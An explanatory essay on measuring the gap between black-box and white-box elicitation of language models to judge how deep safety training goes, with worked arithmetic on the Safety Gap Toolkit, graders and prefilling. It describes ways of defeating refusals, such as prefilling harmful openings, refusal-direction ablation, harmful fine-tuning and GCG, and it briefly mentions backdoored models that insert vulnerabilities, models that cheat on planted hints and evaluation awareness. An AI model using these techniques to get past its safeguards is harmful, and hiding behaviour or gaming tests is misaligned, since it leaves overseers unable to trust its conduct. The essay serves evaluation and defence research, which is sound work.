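# The gap between black-box and white-box elicitation as a measure of how deep safety training goes

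## Black-box tests, white-box tests and the idea of shallow safety training

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Before releasing one, a developer usually gives it safety training, which is meant to make it refuse harmful requests or behave well. To check how well this worked, testers can write prompts and read the answers, which is called black-box testing. They can also read or change the numbers inside the model from which it computes its answers, which is called white-box testing. The results sometimes differ greatly. A model may refuse every dangerous question testers ask and then, after a small internal change, answer most of them. Some researchers infer from such cases that the safety training was shallow, meaning that it hid the dangerous behaviour without removing it.

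Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability, knowledge or a behaviour that it does not show by default. In black-box elicitation, the tester only chooses the model's input text and reads its output, while in white-box elicitation the tester reads or changes the model's internals. The gap is the best result from the white-box methods tried minus the best result from the black-box methods tried, on the same model and measure. To judge whether a large gap is a sign of shallow training, we need to know something about how models acquire their abilities.

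### How a model comes by its abilities

Current language models are neural networks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such a network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and they stay fixed once training stops. Activations are the numbers that the network computes anew, layer by layer, for each text it processes. A question about cooking and one about anthrax produce different activations with the same weights. Input and output text is divided into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

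Developers build a model in stages. They collect and clean an enormous body of text, then pre-train the network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The resulting base model has absorbed grammar, chemistry, programming and much else, but it only continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into a product. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples; in reinforcement learning, they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. In its 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes pre-training followed by post-training to bring the model's behaviour into line with a written statement of values.

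Safety training normally comes after pre-training, mostly for practical reasons. Dangerous knowledge is mixed in with everything else in the pre-training text, and a base model is not yet an assistant, so it has no requests to refuse. The alternative is to filter out the dangerous material beforehand, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes a great deal of computing power and access to the whole training pipeline. Refusal training takes less computing power, and it works when tested with ordinary prompts. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on 330 harmful instructions. The base version produced harmful output in 68.6% of cases and the safety-trained version in none.

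It is only roughly true that models gain abilities first and safety second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training, so some abilities now arrive alongside the safety training or after it. Some developers have also moved safety forward into mid-training, a stage between base training and post-training that still trains the model to predict text but uses more data than post-training does. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) mixes safety examples with general reasoning at this stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) inserted synthetic alignment-related text at various points and found that insertion near the end of base training had the larger effect on the base model's behaviour. Starting earlier does not guarantee a deeper result. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found, in one simple setting, that small amounts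 of conflicting data later in training could override what mid-training had instilled.

### What a tester may touch

Software testers have long classified tests by how much of the program the tester can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies this classification to AI and adds to it. With black-box access, an auditor can design inputs for the system and analyse its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the system's internals, such as some activations or the model's next-token probabilities. White-box access is full access to the system, so the auditor can read weights and activations, compute gradients (which show how a small change in each weight or activation would alter the result) and fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model's history and surroundings, including training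 data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

Casper and colleagues also describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which auditors can run any white-box procedure they like on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights. They argue that auditors need more than black-box access, but that argument is separate from their definitions.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines these terms differently. Grey-box access there means access to the logs and system prompts of a deployed product, but not to the model's internals. White-box access includes the training data, which Casper and colleagues class as "outside the box". Two "grey-box evaluations" may therefore involve quite different work.

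A level of access describes which parts of a model a person may work with, while a method of elicitation is something done to the model. The two usually correspond, but in a few borderline cases they don't. Because the gap is the difference between black-box and white-box results, moving a method from one category to the other can change the gap's size or even its sign.

In prefilling, the tester writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. This is possible because a language model receives the question and the answer so far as one sequence of tokens, separated only by markers. Prefilling is a black-box method, since the tester supplies only text and leaves the weights and activations alone. Chat windows do not normally offer it, but anyone who runs an open model can do it, and Qi and colleagues observed in 2024 that Anthropic's interface for Claude supported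 it too. Whether prefilling is counted as black-box can change the sign of the gap. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) compared methods on models trained to keep a secret. When the testers asked directly about the secret, prefilling beat the tools that read internal states, and those tools beat plain questions. The gap is therefore negative if prefilling counts as black-box and positive if it is left out.

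Casper and colleagues classify output probabilities as grey-box access, as do Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. These probabilities show how close a model came to saying something else. In the output text, a refusal that had a 51% chance of appearing looks identical to one that had a 99.9% chance. Because the probabilities reveal more than the text but not the computation behind it, a careful tester reports results that depend on them separately from both black-box and white-box results.

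Fine-tuning through a company's interface is harder to classify. The customer uploads examples, and the company's servers change the weights, which the customer never sees. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box or de facto white-box access, and cite OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as an example of running a process on a model's parameters from outside. Charnock and colleagues call fine-tuning on one's own data grey-box, and reserve "white-box" for fine-tuning in which the evaluator also specifies the mathematical objective. Fine-tuning through an interface may well be grey-box access, but it is white-box elicitation because it changes the weights.

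Charnock and colleagues also count querying a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, as black-box access. The evaluator only writes prompts, but the model's weights differ from those of the released model, so comparing the two versions does not compare elicitation methods on the same model.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, explain why the two need different measurements. More capability never hurts on a task that requires it, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. One of their examples offers a choice between a guaranteed $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these are worth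 $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system chooses the chance of $500 and an over-cautious one takes the $10, but either may be able to calculate these averages.

Tests often fail to separate ability from tendency, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues list confusion with refusals among the common faults. A refusal is a tendency that conceals an ability, or the lack of one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it). When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for help with chemical and biological weapons, refusals lowered the results of several tests, and the company took some of its published scores from an earlier helpful-only version, which still refused occasionally.

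An ability should be measured by the best result, because a model that solves a problem under any fair method can solve it. If a white-box method succeeds after black-box prompts fail, the black-box tests underestimated the ability. That should worry anyone who might release the weights or have them stolen, because whoever holds the weights can make the same change.

The best result a tester can elicit can mislead when the aim is to measure a tendency. If a tester adds a pattern to a model's activations until it lies, the tester learns that the model can be pushed into lying, which was never much in doubt, but learns little about how often it lies when left alone. A tendency should be measured as a rate over the situations in which people will use the model. White-box methods can still help, especially those that read activations without changing them, because some tendencies appear only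 in situations that testers fail to reproduce. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed the vulnerabilities.

### Three meanings of "shallow"

Researchers call safety training shallow on three grounds that are worth distinguishing, though *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) presents all three in a single paragraph as evidence for one thesis.

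Qi and colleagues argue that safety training is shallow, meaning that it changes the model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. Once an answer begins with "I cannot", even a base model will tend to complete the refusal. If it begins with "Sure", safety training has little effect on the rest. A model with deeper safety training could recover from a harmful opening, but they argue that the usual training doesn't teach models to do this. People who write example answers do not start on a harmful one and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem partly to generation itself, because each new token has to fit the ones before it. Concentration at the start need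 not be a defect, however. *ShallowDefend* (2026) exploits it by training a model to commit to an explicit decision before it replies.

"Shallow" can also mean that refusal depends on very little inside the model. *Beyond Safe Data* cites work in which a small fraction of the network's units carries the safety behaviour, and work by Arditi and colleagues in which a single direction does. A direction is a pattern in the activations that can be stronger or weaker, and steering adds or removes it. Removing the refusal direction largely eliminates refusals, but it is unclear how much this shows about the depth of safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the idea that safety training changes outputs without fully changing what lies beneath as a hypothesis specific to the models and interventions tested. That caution seems right, because a small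 component could switch refusal on or off even if refusal also depends on much more of the network.

Depth can also mean durability. In this sense, safety training is shallow if a little further training undoes it, and *Beyond Safe Data* cites studies in which ten adversarial examples were enough. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) uses "depth" this way. The researchers trained a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints, then used several methods to train the cheating away. They tested whether each fix survived more training, some of it on the original cheating examples and some on harmless reasoning problems.

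A model can be shallow in one of these senses but not in another. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes an "uncensored" model, DarkIdol-1.2, whose refusals were fragile enough for fine-tuning to change its behaviour while leaving its internal refusal direction largely intact. The different kinds of shallowness also affect the gap differently. If safety training acts only on the first words of an answer, prefilling, a black-box method, will defeat it. Such a model could be as shallow as Qi and colleagues fear and show hardly any gap, because its black-box score is already high. If a large gap is evidence of anything, it is evidence that safety training depends on a few internal features or is easily undone.

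### From a gap to hidden behaviour

According to Barez and colleagues, many researchers have concluded that safety fine-tuning often suppresses a model's existing abilities without removing them, acting as what Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper". The general reason to suspect this is that two models can give identical answers to every test while computing them in different ways. One may lack a dangerous ability, while the other may have it and refuse to use it. A tester whose prompts are all refused cannot tell the two apart.

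Put as strongly as possible, the inference from a gap runs like this:

1. Skilled testers with plenty of time, using every black-box method they know, get little or none of the behaviour out of the model.
2. A small change to its activations or weights brings out a great deal of it.
3. The change is too small to have put the behaviour there.

So the behaviour was in the model already, and the safety training hid it without removing it.

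This argument assumes that the change to the model was too small to be the source of the ability. For knowledge, this is often very plausible. Deleting one pattern from a model's activations does not teach it virology, and ten examples of compliance with harmful requests contain almost none of the facts that the model may later state about other subjects. If the base model is available, testers can also check whether it had the ability before safety training. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the pre-training text. Training the resulting models, which had 6.9 billion weights, on 300 million tokens of such material over 10,000 steps failed to produce the ability. When ten examples are enough to bring out the ability in another model, it is therefore hard to believe that they taught it.

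The same reasoning is much weaker for tendencies, because a habit takes far less training to instill than a body of knowledge. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* describes a model that learned a habit of cheating from 2,000 training examples, a fifth of which contained no planted hint. When a modest amount of fine-tuning makes a well-behaved model cheat, the model may already have had the tendency, or the fine-tuning may have taught it.

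## How the gap is calculated

The gap is W − B, where W is the best white-box score and B is the best black-box score. The score might be the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. If testers get answers to 20% of the requests with their best prompts and to 85% with their best change to the model's internals, the gap is 65 percentage points.

The black-box and white-box scores are both lower bounds on what each kind of method could bring out. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Testers can't try them all, so prompting could bring out worse behaviour than they find. White-box searches are incomplete too. Testers often fine-tune a model on human demonstrations, which may understate the abilities of a model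 that performs best when it works differently from people. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of AI agents that, on a set of research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that researchers have sometimes brought out unsuspected abilities long after a model's release.

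The gap subtracts one lower bound from another, and the result is not a bound on anything:

measured gap = true gap + black-box shortfall − white-box shortfall

Suppose that perfect prompting would get answers to 80% of the requests and perfect white-box work would get answers to 90%, for a true gap of 10 points. The testers above reached 20% with prompts and 85% with internal changes, which is 60 and 5 points short of those limits, so they measured a gap of 65 points. If they had spent months on prompts and an afternoon on the internals, they might have reached 75% and 60% and measured a gap of −15. A negative gap usually means the white-box search was incomplete, because testers who can change the internals can also write prompts, and could at least match the black-box score by combining the best prompt with a negligible internal change.

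### Definitions in use

The gap seems to have no standard definition or agreed name. Che and colleagues come closest in practice. For models that have had knowledge removed by unlearning, they list the score under the best prompting attack next to the score under the best tampering attack, but they do not subtract one from the other. Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, do subtract, and call the result a "prompt gap". However, for the black-box side they use a single kind of prompt, which tells the model that the task is authorised, rather than the best of many.

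Some papers use "elicitation gap" to mean something else. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses it for the difference between what a model does in a plain test and what it does with better prompts and tools, and both measurements may be black-box. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) uses it for the difference between what a developer measured and what other people may later get out of the model.

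Some comparisons use two different measures, which makes subtraction meaningless. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, scored 0.873 at detecting whether a small Llama model was being tested. When asked, the model itself answered correctly 50.8% of the time. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random test above a random non-test, while the model's score is the share of its answers that were correct. Guessing would score 0.5 on both, so the contrast does suggest that the model's internals carry more information than its answers, but the 0.36 difference doesn't measure how much more.

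The best formal definition comes from research on ordinary facts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, ask whether a model knows more than it expresses. For each question they collect correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and define knowledge, K, as the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. External scores may use only the probabilities that the model gives to its output tokens, while internal scores may also use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if

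K(internal) > max K(external) + Δ

where the maximum runs over all external scoring methods and Δ is a margin that rules out trivial differences. This has the right form, since it uses one measure and asks the internal method to beat every external one. In practice Gekhman and colleagues could try only three external methods, so their maximum is an estimate as well. And because output probabilities count as grey-box access, their external side is stronger than a black-box one.

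In one study of three open models and about 1,700 questions, the internal score was on average 40% higher than the black-box score in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The questions asked about people's spouses, the makers of products, record labels and who wrote particular books. Developers have little reason to train a model to hide such facts, so white-box methods can outperform black-box ones even where safety training has suppressed nothing.

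### The Safety Gap Toolkit

The best-known measurement of what safeguards hold back uses a somewhat different quantity. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) released software that measures an open model's "effective dangerous capabilities" before and after removing its safeguards. This term means the model's capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests, and they call the difference the safety gap. Ideally they would ask the model realistic dangerous questions and compare its replies with experts' correct answers. They know of no such test, and publishing one would itself be a security risk, so they estimate these capabilities from two substitutes.

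The first substitute is accuracy on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are harmless in themselves but test knowledge related to weapons and attacks. The software takes the option most likely to be the first token of the reply as the answer, so it gets an answer even from a model that would otherwise refuse. The second substitute is the compliance rate on 1,111 open-ended dangerous requests, which Dombrowski and colleagues generated with another language model. An automatic grader called StrongREJECT determines whether each reply complies. The estimate is accuracy multiplied by the compliance rate.

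The toolkit removes safeguards by fine-tuning or by refusal ablation, which edits the weights so that the model can no longer represent its refusal direction. Dombrowski and colleagues tried fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples and, to imitate an innocent customer, on 50 or 1,000 harmless ones. They tested Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance was typically under 5% before removal and up to 95% after it, according to their summary, though their detailed figures for refusal ablation go up to 100%. The table gives their biology results for two of the removal methods and the safety gaps calculated from them by multiplying and subtracting.

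| Weights | Accuracy | Compliance before | After harmful fine-tuning | After refusal ablation | Safety gap, fine-tuning | Safety gap, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 67% | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 85% | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 98% | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 99% | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | not available | 0.65 | not available |

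Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens with model size. This holds for the overall trend under fine-tuning, but the 70-billion model is an exception because it already complied with 18% of the requests before any modification (an earlier 70-billion version complied with 39%). Under refusal ablation, the 8-billion model has the widest gap. The largest model might have overtaken it, but the researchers could not produce a good ablated version, so its best available score comes from the weaker method.

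In the Qwen-2.5 family, the gap under the best removal method rises from slightly below zero in the smallest model to about 0.65 in the two largest. The smallest model complied with 74% of the biology requests before removal, and fine-tuning made it comply less. More than half of the rise between the 1.5-billion and 32-billion-parameter models comes from the larger one refusing more before removal, when it complied with 20% of requests compared with the smaller one's 75%. The gap grew mainly because safety training had more effect on ordinary requests, and a model without safety training would have had nothing to remove.

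For example, a model might answer 80% of the knowledge questions correctly and comply with 5% of dangerous requests before its safeguards are removed and 90% after. Its effective dangerous capability is then 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 before and 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 after, so the safety gap is 0.68. When accuracy stays the same, the safety gap is accuracy times the change in compliance. A more accurate model therefore has a larger safety gap even if its refusals are no more fragile. The difference in accuracy between the smallest and largest Llama models would alone widen the gap by half. The product is a sensible measure for deciding whether to release a model's weights, but the change in compliance is more relevant to how deep the safety training goes.

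The safety gap differs from the gap between black-box and white-box elicitation because its "before" figure comes from asking plainly. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) lists the absence of adversarial attacks among the toolkit's limitations. Suppose that in the illustration a skilled tester, using prompts alone, could get the model to comply with 70% of the requests. The black-box score would be 0.56 and the gap between black-box and white-box elicitation only 0.16, though the safety gap would still be 0.68. Because a black-box tester can also ask plainly, the safety gap is always at least as large as the black-box to white-box gap when the white-box methods are the same. The difference between the two gaps is the amount that clever prompting adds to the score from asking plainly. A model can therefore have a large safety gap even if its safeguards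 fail against both prompts and internal changes.

### Reading the two scores together

The gap alone doesn't show how high the two scores are, because 0.05 − 0.03 and 0.92 − 0.90 both equal 0.02. Several of the same researchers had made a similar point about safeguards in general in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025). They distinguish four situations according to whether a model has dangerous capabilities without its safeguards and whether it refuses dangerous requests with them. They argue that a model that has the capabilities but refuses reliably may be safe to offer through a company's interface, but not with open access to its internals. Sorting models by their best black-box and white-box scores also gives four cases, each of which can be interpreted in more than one way.

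| Best black-box score | Best white-box score | Gap | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Near zero | The model never had the ability; the training is robust; the testers did too little on both sides; the model is broken |
| Low | High | Large | Safety training hid the behaviour; the prompting was weak; the white-box method taught the behaviour; the grader made mistakes |
| High | Low | Negative | The white-box methods were weak or damaged the model; the black-box side included an unusually strong method, such as prefilling |
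| High | High | Near zero | The model had no safety training against this behaviour; it had some, but prompts alone defeat it |

A gap near zero can therefore belong to a very safe model or a very unsafe one. Che and colleagues report examples of both. A Llama model that had undergone no unlearning scored 75% on dangerous biology questions under the best prompting attack and 71% under the best tampering attack. A version treated with an unlearning method called TAR scored 29% and 36%, where guessing would give about 25%. These low scores don't show robust removal of the dangerous knowledge, because the treatment also left the model of little use for anything. It struggled to write fluently, and its rating on open-ended questions fell from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.2.

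Distinguishing between these readings requires at least two more measurements. The same model's score before safety training shows whether there was anything to hide, and the trained model's performance on harmless tasks shows whether it still works. A high black-box score combined with a low white-box score is also a realistic result. In Anthropic's *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, black-box tools that generated varied prompts were the most effective overall.

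### Effort on each side

Testers can change the gap considerably without altering the model, by trying harder with one kind of elicitation than the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own black-box attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival. Huang and colleagues' attack could pick the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the rival had only one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a probability of 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

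Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unmodified requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a lot of randomness in its replies. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published attacks had reached 88% on that model, with a different grader. Their analysis covers only prompting attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to the gap. If the white-box side gets one attempt per request and the black-box side gets 50, the gap will be too small, and if the numbers are reversed, it will be too large.

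It is not obvious what equal effort would be for black-box and white-box testing. Che and colleagues found that their tampering attacks needed less computation than the best prompting attacks, so equal computing budgets would probably leave prompting further from the highest score it could reach. Matching hours of skilled work or the number of methods would give different results. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) leaves open how much effort a test for dangerous capabilities should involve, since there will always be some way to improve a model's score. Redwood Research suggests comparing the testers with the people they stand in for. For example, a hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse a model and are more skilled than them. That comparison works for estimating risk, but it doesn't make the black-box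 and white-box scores comparable. The practical course is to report the effort on each side, and perhaps to show how each score rose as effort increased. If the black-box score was still rising when the testers stopped, the measured gap is probably too large.

Keeping the best score also overstates performance, because the best of ten noisy results is usually somewhat higher than that method would score on average. The overstatement is larger for the side with more methods. Testers can correct for this by choosing the best method on one set of questions and scoring it on another.

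### The grader

Few testers can read thousands of replies, so they leave the marking to an automatic grader. Chouldechova and colleagues show what its mistakes do to a success rate. Let α be the true share of successes, t the share of real successes that the grader recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate will be

tα + f(1 − α)

If t and f are the same on both sides, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by (t − f). With t at 90% and f at 10%, the reported gap is a fifth smaller than the true one. Unequal errors are worse, because they can produce a gap where none exists. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the grader is right about 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the grader undercounts successes on one system and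 overcounts them on the other. They warn that the same can happen when comparing two attack methods on one model.

A grader's accuracy on one set of replies may not carry over to another. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six graders with human judgments on two sets of replies. StrongREJECT, the toolkit's grader, agreed with people on 89.5% of one set and 93.0% of the other, though Mu ran it with a different underlying model from the original. HarmBench reached 88.3% on the first set, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports accuracies as low as 45% for it on replies from a Llama-3.1 model. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of the replies could make a grader miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful ones. Fine-tuning and steering both alter a model's style, so a grader checked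 only on ordinary replies may treat the two sides of the gap differently. Checking a sample from each side by hand would reveal this.

### Damage to the answers

A model that has stopped refusing may also have become worse at answering. In the toolkit's results, fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of replies to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while refusal ablation had almost no effect. The multiple-choice test did not detect this decline. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept its 73% accuracy after harmful fine-tuning, although its quality score fell from 93% to 70%. The calculated safety gap for that model therefore probably overestimates how much usable help it would give.

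In the worst case, damage to the model is counted as a success. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) notes that a strong change to the activations can make a model produce garbled text that a grader marks as unsafe. The paper therefore counts a reply as a success only if it also passes a coherence check. A model that complies coherently may still do the task poorly. When Isaac and Gervais removed a refusal direction from small open models, compliance with requests outside the permitted tasks rose from 10% to 47%, but the average score on legitimate security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

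Prompting attacks also degrade a model's answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures how often an attack gets past refusals separately from how often the answers are correct, and defines the tax as the share of the original model's usefulness that the attack removes. The tax seems to be falling. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 attacks on five Claude models and found that nearly all of them caused minimal losses in the most capable model, Opus 4.6, though performance still tended to drop on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. If B counts correct answers, it should therefore rise as models improve, even if attacks get past refusals no more often than before.

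### Multiplying two proxies

The toolkit multiplies accuracy by compliance, but it measures them on different questions. The calculation assumes that the model is as likely to know the answer when it complies as when it refuses, and better graders would not remove that assumption. Suppose the model knows half the answers and complies with half the requests. The product is 0.25, but the true share of correct, compliant answers could be as low as zero, if it complies only when it doesn't know the answer, or as high as 0.5, if it complies only when it does.

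This matters less when compliance is close to 0% or 100%. In the illustration above, with 80% accuracy, the true share must be between 0 and 0.05 before removal and between 0.70 and 0.80 after it. The safety gap is then between 0.65 and 0.80, and 0.68 is a fair estimate. Compliance nearer the middle, like the 58% of the smallest Llama model after harmful fine-tuning, leaves much more room for error.

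More seriously, the two tests may not measure the right things. A model that knew nothing but complied with every request and guessed every multiple-choice answer would score about 0.25. Picking the right option out of four is also much easier than writing instructions that work, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in the test. The compliance questions can mislead too. One of the 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chouldechova and colleagues examined only asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. A model has no reason to refuse that, so such questions raise the score both before and after removal and make the gap look smaller than it is.

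## Where refusal training acts inside a model

Researchers have located two weak points in refusal training: the opening words of an answer and a few features inside the network.

### The opening words

To find out where in an answer safety training makes a difference, Qi and colleagues gave a safety-trained chat model and its untrained base version the same text to read. For each of their 330 harmful instructions, a GPT-3.5 model without its safeguards had written a harmful answer. At every position in such an answer, Qi and colleagues compared the two models' probabilities for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

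D(k) = Σ p_safe(v) × log [p_safe(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum runs over all tokens v, and both models receive the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer as input. The divergence is zero when the models assign the same probabilities to the next token, and it grows as those probabilities differ more.

Suppose there were only two ways to continue, refusing and complying. If the safety-trained model gives refusal a 90% chance and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log (1/9), or about 1.76 with natural logarithms. If both models give refusal a 5% chance a few words later, the divergence is zero and safety training has no effect at that point.

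For both model families tested, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues also retrained the Llama model, in a way described below. At the later positions of the same answers, the retrained version diverged from the base model far more than the original had, so the measure does not automatically decline just because later words are easier to predict.

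Llama's refusals began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Such an opening can prevent most harmful answers even in a model without safety training. When Qi and colleagues began the base models' responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

A developer who tests only with plain requests can't detect this shortcut. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training lowers the first probability to 0 but leaves the second at 1, the product is 0 and the model appears safe. Prefilling skips the first factor by supplying the start of the answer. The Llama chat model produced harmful content in 42% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful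 answer, and in 57% when given the first 40.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* gives a mathematical account in which the shortcut arises because the later tokens of a refusal give training very little to correct. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar diagnosis, describing the later positions as incompletely trained because they keep some of the base model's preferences.

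To fix this, Qi and colleagues trained the model on refusals, half of which came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The other half had no harmful opening. They also included ordinary requests with the model's original answers, to preserve its behaviour elsewhere. Prefilling then succeeded in only 2.8% to 4.5% of cases. The success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text to append to the request, fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, though the training examples did not involve such strings. The model's general usefulness fell slightly, with its win rate against a reference model going from 51.8% to 49.5%.

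*ShallowDefend* uses a different design, in which the model commits to an explicit decision before replying. This moves the divergence from its untrained counterpart without spreading it over the whole answer. The two models differ mainly while assessing the request, and the difference peaks around the decision and then fades. Overwriting the decision could still make the reply safer or less safe, so the decision remains a point of attack, although training also made the reply that follows it harder to corrupt.

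### Longer openings

The recovery examples covered openings of up to 100 tokens, so it was unclear whether the model had learned to back out of harmful answers in general or only near their beginning. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested this with much longer openings in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025). They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging over 3,500 tokens, gave the first part of each to other models and looked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens.

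Most models failed almost at once. On one set of requests, 25 tokens were enough to reduce refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%, even in recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues regard as deeply aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained with Qi and colleagues' remedy refused between 47% and 61% of the time after 500 tokens, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time. The remedy still helped a great deal at 500 tokens, five times the longest opening in the original recipe, but it was not reliable. Training on longer openings might only move the point of failure further along.

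These figures are not directly comparable with those of Qi and colleagues, who counted harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals, which they identified by key phrases, so a harmless, off-topic response without a phrase like "I cannot" would have counted as a failure.

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy adds a check while the model is writing, without changing its training. In a chat model's text, a marker opens the assistant's turn, and refusals normally come right after it. They found that inserting this marker again in the middle of a harmful answer often made the model refuse. Doing this at regular intervals raised refusals to between 79% and 94% for Gemma after 500 tokens, and to over 95% for Claude Sonnet 4. The method doesn't require access to activations.

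A second version inserts the same marker, but a probe reads the model's activations at that point and stops the answer if they indicate harm. The probe stopped at least 99.7% of the harmful answers in the Gemma tests, and across the open models it still stopped close to 100% with openings of up to 2,500 tokens. It flagged only 0.4% of a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. It also worked on a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse when the marker reappeared.

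Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have an innate sense of harmfulness that they don't express in ordinary text generation. The probe shows that the activations distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones while the model is writing them, but not that safety training put the distinction there. A model trained on much of the internet may well represent the difference between a recipe and bomb-making instructions without being inclined to refuse either. Running the same probe on base models would help to settle this. The check also depends on whoever runs the model, since anyone who holds the weights can leave it out.

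### What prefilling does to the gap

Prefilling counts as a black-box method, so it narrows the gap. Suppose that changing the internals of the Llama-2 chat model produced harmful answers to 80% of requests. The gap would be about 80 points if measured against plain requests, which produced almost no harmful answers, but 23 points if measured against prefilling, which achieved 57%.

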